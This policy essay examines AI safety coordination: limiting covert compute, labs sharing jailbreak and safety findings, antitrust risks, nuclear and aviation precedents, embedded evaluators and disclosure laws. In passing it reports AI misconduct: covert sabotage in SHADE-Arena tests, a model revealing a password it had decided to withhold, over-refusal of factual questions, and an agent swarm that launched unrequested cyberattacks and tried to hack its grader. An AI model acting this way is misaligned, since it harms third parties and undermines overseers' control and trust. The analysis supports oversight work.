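Controlling chip production is more reliable because it works regardless of the hidden site's size. If every new chip goes to a monitored facility, a covert project can't grow beyond the chips it had at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a secret factory for advanced chips would be larger and easier to detect than the small data centres it supplied. But even a fixed stock of chips becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve, so the agreement also has to slow research on algorithms.

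Research is the hardest part to verify. Scher cites a finding that developers could have produced about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, too few for any known method to detect reliably. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a covert project would still need a bigger cluster to find out which ones work at scale. Scher also expects a legal ban to deter most researchers and investors, and speculates that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though AI systems that do research could make up for the missing people.

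How long a covert project would take depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose a project has 1.5% of the world's chips and, with today's algorithms, needs as much computation as all the world's chips could do in a year. Nobody knows how much a superintelligence would need. If algorithms stopped improving, the project would take 67 years. If they became three times as efficient each year, it would do 1.5% of the work in the first year, then 4.5%, 13.5% and 40.5%, and would finish during the fifth. If research restrictions slowed progress so that efficiency tripled only once a decade, it would take about 20 years.

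Many supporters of an agreement accept that it would only buy time. Astral Codex Ten argues that rivals that don't trust each other can no longer make a deal once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware. They should therefore use the decade or two before then to learn how to make advanced AI safe. *AI 2040* proposes having AI systems about as capable as top human experts do the safety research for much of that time. The MIRI drafters think building such systems at this stage is too risky. They accept that world leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a covert project succeeds and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

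## Can rival companies share safety information and keep their trade secrets?

AI companies can help one another with safety without a treaty or a search for hidden chips. A company that discovers a way around a model's safeguards can warn its competitors. Six large American developers have had an agreement to do this since March 2025, and two of them have tested each other's released models. Trade secrets limit what companies share, but an ordinary contract solves much of that problem. The companies worry more about lawsuits, and competition law becomes a serious obstacle once they also want to agree to slow development.

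### What a confidentiality agreement protects

A confidentiality agreement keeps a shared method legally secret by obliging the recipient to keep it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court said that owners lose their right to a trade secret if they disclose it to someone who has no such duty. If the recipient misuses the method, the owner can ask a court for an injunction and damages. If the misuse was wilful, the owner can also ask for an additional award of up to twice the damages.

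To keep a trade secret protected, a company that shares it under a confidentiality agreement has to follow the agreement's terms. In the late 1990s a small company called Convolve showed the disk-drive maker Seagate a way to make drives faster and quieter. Their contract required Convolve to confirm in writing, within 20 days, that anything it had said aloud was confidential. Convolve didn't always do this, and in 2013 a federal appeals court held that it had lost trade secret protection for the information it hadn't confirmed.

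Even a careful company can't stop a competitor from independently discovering its trade secrets. Suppose one AI company tells another, in confidence, about a change to training that made its model less deceptive. If the second company later uses something similar, the first may suspect theft, while the second may insist that its researchers were already working on the idea. Sharing is therefore risky for the recipient too, and companies sometimes refuse to look at a competitor's secrets for this reason. A narrow agreement reduces the risk by stating what each side may share and what the other may do with it.

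### What companies still fear

Employees take what they learn to their next job. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all based in California, which does not enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. In 2017 Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber, alleging that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before leaving to found a start-up that Uber bought. Uber settled for shares worth about $245 million. Waymo had a record of the downloads, but there would be no such record if a safety researcher simply remembered how a rival fixed a problem.

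Safety findings can also contain clues to training methods. A warning that a model has learned to deceive the system that grades it is more useful if it includes how the grading worked and when the deception appeared, but a developer would usually hide those details. Letting a rival test a model is another risk to trade secrets. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, points out that anyone who can question a model can collect its answers and use them to train a cheaper imitation, known as distillation.

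A warning from a rival may make a company easier to sue. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, said that if a company released a model after a competitor had warned about it, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan argues that a company can avoid creating a record of such warnings by staying out of testing schemes. That is only partly true, because the company's own failed tests also leave records, and American courts don't always accept ignorance as an excuse. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug operators didn't carry radios at the time.

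Companies also worry about publicity, because one that admits its failures looks worse than a competitor that keeps quiet, even if the competitor's models are more dangerous. This matters less when companies share information confidentially, provided that nothing leaks and that sharing a finding doesn't oblige the company to report it to a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against such an obligation, arguing that companies would rationally share less.

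### What six companies have agreed to share

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, all the members signed an information-sharing agreement. The Forum's staff had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

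The agreement covers three kinds of information. Members can tell one another about flaws in their models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or corrupted training data. They can share information about threats, such as the methods of a group trying to break in. They can also warn one another about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and acting without human direction.

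A recipient may use the information only for listed safety purposes, such as improving tests, blocking attacks or planning for incidents. For instance, it may generate artificial training data to fix a known safety gap. The categories don't require anyone to disclose weights, training recipes or release dates. The third category is probably the most sensitive, because a company that reports a dangerous ability in an unreleased model also reveals something about its position in the race.

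The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols under the agreement. They had also used this material to develop guidance and test data for questions that either a legitimate scientist or an attacker might ask. Three months later, the Forum said the scheme had led to concrete improvements in safety and security across its member companies.

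Outsiders can't easily check how well AI companies share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists only three public documents about its information-sharing scheme, and none of them gives a count of warnings or describes a specific flaw that one company fixed because another reported it. Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing jailbreaks would help attackers, but the Forum could publish totals without that risk.

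The agreement is also voluntary, so a member can share a routine jailbreak and keep its worst accident to itself. SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese developers don't belong to the Forum, though it plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. The scheme shows that competitors can share some safety information while keeping their trade secrets. It offers much less evidence about whether they would share a finding that could hurt their business.

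### The 2025 tests and the contract that followed

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. They published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI used the public programming interface (API), which lets any paying customer send prompts to a model from software. Both companies switched off some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

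The Claude models generally followed a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. In tests for scheming, meaning deception in pursuit of a hidden goal, o3 and Sonnet 4 behaved best overall. In one transcript, Opus 4 wrote in its private reasoning that a user was trying to trick it into revealing a password, decided to return a blank answer, and then printed the password.

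Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with plainly harmful requests, and OpenAI replied that its newer GPT-5 had improved on this. VentureBeat reports that the companies also used SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can secretly sabotage a task, and that the Claude models succeeded more often at subtle sabotage. So each company published evidence that its competitor's models were better in some respect.

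OpenAI cautioned against treating the results as a ranking. It knew its own models much better than Anthropic's, and its testers had developed some of the prompts by probing OpenAI models, so the Claude models may have had weaknesses that those prompts missed. But a major aim was to find unfamiliar weaknesses, and Anthropic's tests included unusual scenarios that OpenAI's own testing had not emphasised, such as whether a model would act as a whistleblower.

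The tests revealed few secrets, since customers could already use the models. They did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. According to TechBriefly, Anthropic later cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking a rule against using Claude to improve competing products. The OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said this had nothing to do with the safety tests. Whatever the facts of that dispute, even limited access is awkward because a safety team and a product team send their questions through the same interface, and the model's owner can't always tell what the answers are for.

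In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic tried to formalise such testing. They and their lawyers discussed a legally binding contract to look for vulnerabilities and dangers in each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the talks that September, and *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, summarised the terms. Each company would have had API access to models the other already sold, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

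Ehsan, relaying a podcast's account of the reporting, writes that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan suspects that the lawyers saw an immediate commercial cost in revealing a model's weak points and only a vague safety benefit. The reported terms don't support this guess especially well. The contract excluded unreleased models and addressed distillation by forbidding the tester to keep data, and the companies had already published each other's weak points a year earlier without a binding contract.

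Other explanations fit at least as well. A binding contract would have turned each warning into a formal record that a plaintiff could use. The companies may have disagreed about who could publish the results, or decided that testing released models wasn't worth the effort. No public evidence favours any one explanation, so the episode doesn't show that trade secrecy stopped the deal.

Excluding unreleased models was a weakness, however. A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a rival's test would come too late to prevent an accident before then. Earlier testing would expose more valuable secrets to the rival, but an independent evaluator embedded in the company could do the testing without being a competitor.

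### When cooperation becomes a cartel

Competition law prevents companies from cooperating with competitors at their customers' expense. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of exchanging information against the harm to competition. They are much stricter about agreements between competitors to limit what they produce.

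A safety motive doesn't automatically excuse an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act doesn't allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful.

Rival companies that share research can face antitrust suits if the government thinks they are also agreeing to slow down. In the 1950s and 1960s, American carmakers agreed to share research and patents on devices to reduce exhaust pollution. The Justice Department sued them in 1969, alleging that they had used the arrangement to delay the devices and had agreed that none of them would install the equipment before a set date. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing and accepted limits on sharing unpublished research.

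In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He proposed that each company allow embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments finally seek a global arrangement. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Amodei also thought certain conversations about safety would require a narrow antitrust waiver, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

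OpenAI disagreed about the waiver. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said two days after the essay appeared that the company wouldn't wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to coordinate on safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent.

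The two positions are easier to reconcile if they concern different activities:

| What the companies do | Main risk to trade secrets | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about a jailbreak | Small | Low, if they discuss nothing else |
| Test one another's released models | Distillation, and knowledge of weak points | Low to moderate, depending on who learns what |
| Agree on safety tests that every model must pass before release | Small, if they share only the tests | Moderate, because the tests could delay products or exclude smaller rivals |
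| Agree not to train a more capable model before a certain date | Small, unless they check compliance | High without government authority |

OpenAI's argument is strongest for warnings, and Amodei's is strongest for a joint slowdown. Each company can slow down alone, and companies that all slow down because a law requires it aren't conspiring. A private agreement to slow down is more difficult, and secrecy adds to the difficulty. Confidential meetings between competitors protect trade secrets, but they also give regulators more reason to suspect a cartel.

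Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a limited antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Congress had passed a similar protection for sharing information about cyber threats in 2015. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an effort to attach the proposal to the annual defence bill, but Claims Journal judged that AI legislation had little chance of passing that year. US antitrust regulators were already signalling scepticism about an exemption, according to a photo caption in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), which doesn't identify the regulators. As reported, the bill would protect only information sharing, so companies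 that agreed to slow down would still be exposed to antitrust action.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic* they allege that the companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products, in breach of the Sherman Act. They seek an injunction and triple damages on behalf of a class of customers. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes the plaintiffs' alleged loss as a drop in the value of their subscriptions. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American law generally protects such requests, even when competitors make them together.

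Stan notes that the complaint relies on press reports and public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They don't allege that the safety concerns are insincere. They cite the discussion of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

The complaint has an obvious weakness, which is that executives who publicly support slowing down haven't necessarily agreed with each other to do it, and Lehane spoke only of coordination on safety. American courts require a plaintiff to allege facts that suggest an agreement, since competitors may make similar choices independently. But the lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. If a request for legal permission can become evidence of guilt, a cautious lawyer may advise a company not to ask, and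 perhaps not to discuss coordination with rivals either.

### How nuclear operators and airlines share their failures

Two older industries learned to share information about their failures after keeping quiet about them had killed people or come close to it. One was nuclear power. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was undamaged because it was running at low power. Nobody effectively warned the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a similar reactor. Eighteen months later, they made the same mistake at high power, and about half the core melted.

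American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each site about every two years and give it a confidential grade. INPO reports the grades to the chief executives of its members, so the manager of a poorly run plant is embarrassed in front of colleagues but not in public. The industry's own insurance company considers the grades when setting premiums. In 1988 INPO sent a scathing assessment of the Peach Bottom plant, where operators had slept on duty, to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

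The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended the approach abroad in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. It brought Soviet and Western operators into one organisation before the Cold War ended, and they began visiting one another's plants.

In 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, but United had warned only its own pilots. Since 2007 more than 40 airlines have contributed flight-recorder data and voluntary crew reports to Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme of the Federal Aviation Administration. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, combines the data and removes identifying details. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but can't look up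 a named competitor.

Pooling safety information matters most for rare events. If six companies each had an independent 10% chance of encountering a particular fault in a year, the chance that at least one would encounter it would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

Both industries became much safer. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Sharing doesn't explain all of the gains, because regulators also tightened their rules and equipment improved. Sharing also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid, which both INPO and government inspectors had missed. After a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found 85 recent near misses there in data collected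 before the crash.

AI companies meet only some of the conditions that helped these schemes work:

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Airlines | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes, through public fear and new rules | Yes, for the same reasons | Partly, since a rival might also gain customers |
| Safety knowledge is separate from what they compete on | Largely, since all sell the same electricity | Largely, since they compete on fares and routes | Often not, since a more reliable model is a better product |
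| They measure failures in the same way | Yes, for example by counting shutdowns | Yes, from flight recorders | Rarely, because definitions and tests differ |
| The law protects what they share | Yes, courts have let the regulator keep INPO's reports confidential | Yes, by statute, with limits on punishing honest mistakes | Mostly by contract |
| Someone can put pressure on a careless member | Yes, other operators, the insurer and the regulator | Yes, the regulator | Weakly |

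The nuclear example is a limited precedent for fierce rivals because in 1979 most American utilities had regional monopolies and little reason to hide operating methods from one another. But INPO survived after many plants began selling power in competitive markets. Airlines are a closer comparison because they were already competitors when ASIAS began, yet they give it detailed records of their own mistakes.

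Some of the missing conditions are easier to create than others. Congress could protect shared safety reports from use in lawsuits, and a neutral body could collect incidents, remove the companies' names and develop common definitions. Insurers could require companies to take part. Separating safety from competition would be harder, but companies could start by sharing failures, as the nuclear operators and airlines did, and keep their solutions secret. A report that one company's agents attacked outside computers during a test can prompt a competitor to check its own systems, even if it never learns how the first company fixed the problem.

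Both older industries acted after a frightening accident gave them a common interest. In his essay, Amodei asks AI companies to respond similarly to a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had requested. The incident caused little economic damage and hurt no one, but he urges every frontier company to act as if the failure had been its own.

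## Can outside evaluators and disclosure laws get past trade secrecy?

A company that won't give competitors access to its unreleased models may still give it to an outside evaluator who promises to keep its secrets. The evaluator can then tell the public how dangerous the models are without revealing how the company built them. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed this idea in September 2026. It works better for questions about risk such as whether a company keeps its safety promises than for the question of how much AI is speeding up AI research, because the evidence needed to measure that speedup would also help competitors.

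### A desk inside the company

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them.

The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Accenture's AI business tests Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

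In October Anthropic gave similar access to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and office space. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, cautions that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

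Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors can order a bank to change course, a power METR lacks over Anthropic. But METR can publish its conclusions, while bank supervisors keep their ratings secret. Even access and authority may not be enough. Federal Reserve supervisors had seen many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems but hadn't forced it to fix them. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from them, which depositors didn't know about.

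On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
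3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people running the controls and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". As reported, the accord does not specify who chooses the outside auditor or what the auditor may see and publish.

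### What access can yield

Before any of these promises, METR investigated the 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers, including Hugging Face's. METR studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. A victim could see what the agents did to its systems, but the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's records.

Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, cites METR's report when he describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". They sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded their work. This behaviour worried him more than the damage it caused. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. METR's investigation inside OpenAI helped persuade him that the whole industry should slow down, without OpenAI giving Anthropic its weights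 or training methods.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that METR described its methods in an appendix but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra, a member of METR, thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as its authors can.

OpenAI had an unusual reason to cooperate. Its agents had attacked another company, so it probably couldn't have kept the incident secret for long. A company takes a bigger risk if it invites evaluators to study an accident that nobody outside the company knows about.

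### The dispute over publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised them "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators published. The two people said the companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026).

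The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to a rival. The safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But staff may be less frank about a safety problem when a colleague is listening, and an evaluator who knows only one company can't easily compare its precautions with those of others.

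A third person told Reuters that a company's most valuable intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge risk, a problem that such safeguards can't solve. For example, a new training method might make a model more capable but also more likely to hide its reasoning. An evaluator could warn the public that the model hides its reasoning, but outside scientists who didn't know about the method would struggle to judge how serious the problem was or whether other models might share it.

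Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. Reuters saw one contract stating that companies already using the contract let evaluators publish confidential details without consent, so companies' practices evidently varied.

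Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its terms with METR, which Сизов (2026) describes in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic gave up any right to block publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it doesn't reveal the removed information.

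Contact with METR became an issue in a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was conducted, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

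The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both accounts may be partly true, because a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator about a real danger. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Evaluators depend on employees to point them to the right records, and employees may keep quiet if they can't tell which conversations could get them fired. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, but a written guarantee against retaliation would be a stronger protection.

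### What readers can learn from a redacted report

Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports and withholds some of the evidence behind them. In its February 2026 report, it argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence in the report inadequate. For example, Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and it counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. Someone who read only the summary would have had trouble noticing this. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, largely because of evidence that appeared later, including METR's own tests.

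The August report shows how much a redacted version can leave out. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

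The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but hid how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. Admitting the uncertainty probably wouldn't have helped a competitor copy Anthropic's methods, though it would have revealed a little about the company's position in the race. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. They also thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

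METR published a longer study of the same question on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed some fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

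Readers of the study could still learn a good deal:

| Question | METR's published answer |
|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's models improving? | About twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising |
| What do benchmark scores show? | Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Does the result depend on the analysis? | Yes, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times |
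| What if the data include other developers' models? | The estimate falls to 1.4 times |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80%, but METR is very unsure |

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outside scientists couldn't see it. In the report, Anthropic describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside scientists had to trust METR's judgement where their own would have been most useful.

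Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, a broader right than it had claimed in its October terms. METR began work in August, so earlier terms may have applied. Reports under the October terms might be fuller, or Anthropic might define the protected categories broadly enough to remove much the same material.

Redactions don't always matter this much. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it withheld details of a checklist of safety assurances, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. When asked about the evaluation, Sato said that none of these redactions had affected its conclusions. Evidence that a model can carry out a dangerous task may reveal little about how a company trained it, but it is much harder to show why research is accelerating without revealing the methods responsible.

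Cotra argues that evaluators should publish their verdicts and as much of their evidence as possible, so that outsiders can judge whether an evaluator is competent or too friendly to the company. Publishing the evidence also helps other companies, which learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents because exchanging detailed information privately is socially and legally difficult. A redaction that protects one company's lead can therefore also prevent competitors from adopting its precautions.

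### What disclosure laws require

Embedded evaluators have no statutory right to be inside Anthropic. The law does require frontier developers to disclose some information whether or not they want to, and the three main regimes handle secrets differently:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
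| What the public sees | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Similar safety disclosures | Summaries of a company's safety framework and model reports, where needed to manage serious risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people face imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the full safety documents | Nobody outside the company automatically | Much as in California | The EU's AI Office |

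Under SB 53, a developer doesn't have to send the state the full text of the documents it redacts, but it must give California's emergency services office regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These summaries are useful because the public may not know that those models exist. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies seeking valuations above a trillion dollars.

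New York's legislature originally wanted officials to see more. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have entitled them to read a developer's safety plan on request, with only the redactions federal law required. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the act much closer to SB 53. The final act also creates an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee developers.

The EU comes closest to giving a public body the full evidence. Companies can comply with its AI Act by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign. Signatories give the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports without redactions, except those required by national security law. The summaries they publish can leave out sensitive commercial information. The code also requires outside evaluators for the riskiest models, unless a model is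 similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The European Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and its officials must protect trade secrets.

The code covers the theft of model weights better than SB 53 does. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including such a theft, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt.

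Whistleblower laws are another way around trade secrecy, but they mostly protect people who go to the authorities. SB 53's protection for safety staff covers reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A separate California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government. New York's general whistleblower law also covers former employees and contractors. Federal law shields people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected legal violation.

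METR is neither a government agency nor a law firm, so an employee who tells it about a danger may lack the protection they would have if they told the attorney general. A company can solve this by authorising such conversations, and a legislature could do so by adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients. EU law is broader in that it allows a whistleblower to reveal trade secrets when necessary to expose a breach of the AI Act. It is less clear how far this would help someone who works in California.

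Outside these legal minimums, companies disclose very unequal amounts. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they revealed about their models' data, training, use and effects. The average was 41, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also made the criteria stricter. Some of the scores were:

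| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI | 14 |

IBM doesn't compete to build the most capable models, so it may have less to lose from openness. But its score shows that a company can sell AI and be far more transparent than the leading developers. The index measures only how much a company discloses, so a company with a high score could still have dangerous models.

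### Who chooses the evaluator?

A supposedly independent evaluator may owe its position to the company it evaluates. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that supervision works in banking because the government requires it. Without that requirement, Karpf expects embedded evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Karpf also notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earn much less may hope to join the company they are judging.

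METR's conduct so far is some evidence against this. It criticised Anthropic's February evidence, questioned the company's view of its warning threshold in August, and told readers how much Anthropic had redacted in November. But Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A company can also choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

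A company that chooses its own evaluator can bias the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose the evidence is ambiguous, and each of five qualified evaluators has an independent 30% chance of judging the risk unacceptable. With a randomly assigned evaluator, the company has a 30% chance of a bad verdict. If it could predict all five verdicts and choose accordingly, it would get a bad one only if all five evaluators judged the risk unacceptable, a probability of about 0.2% (0.3⁵). Companies can't predict verdicts that well, and evaluators who see the same evidence will often agree, but even a rough guess would help.

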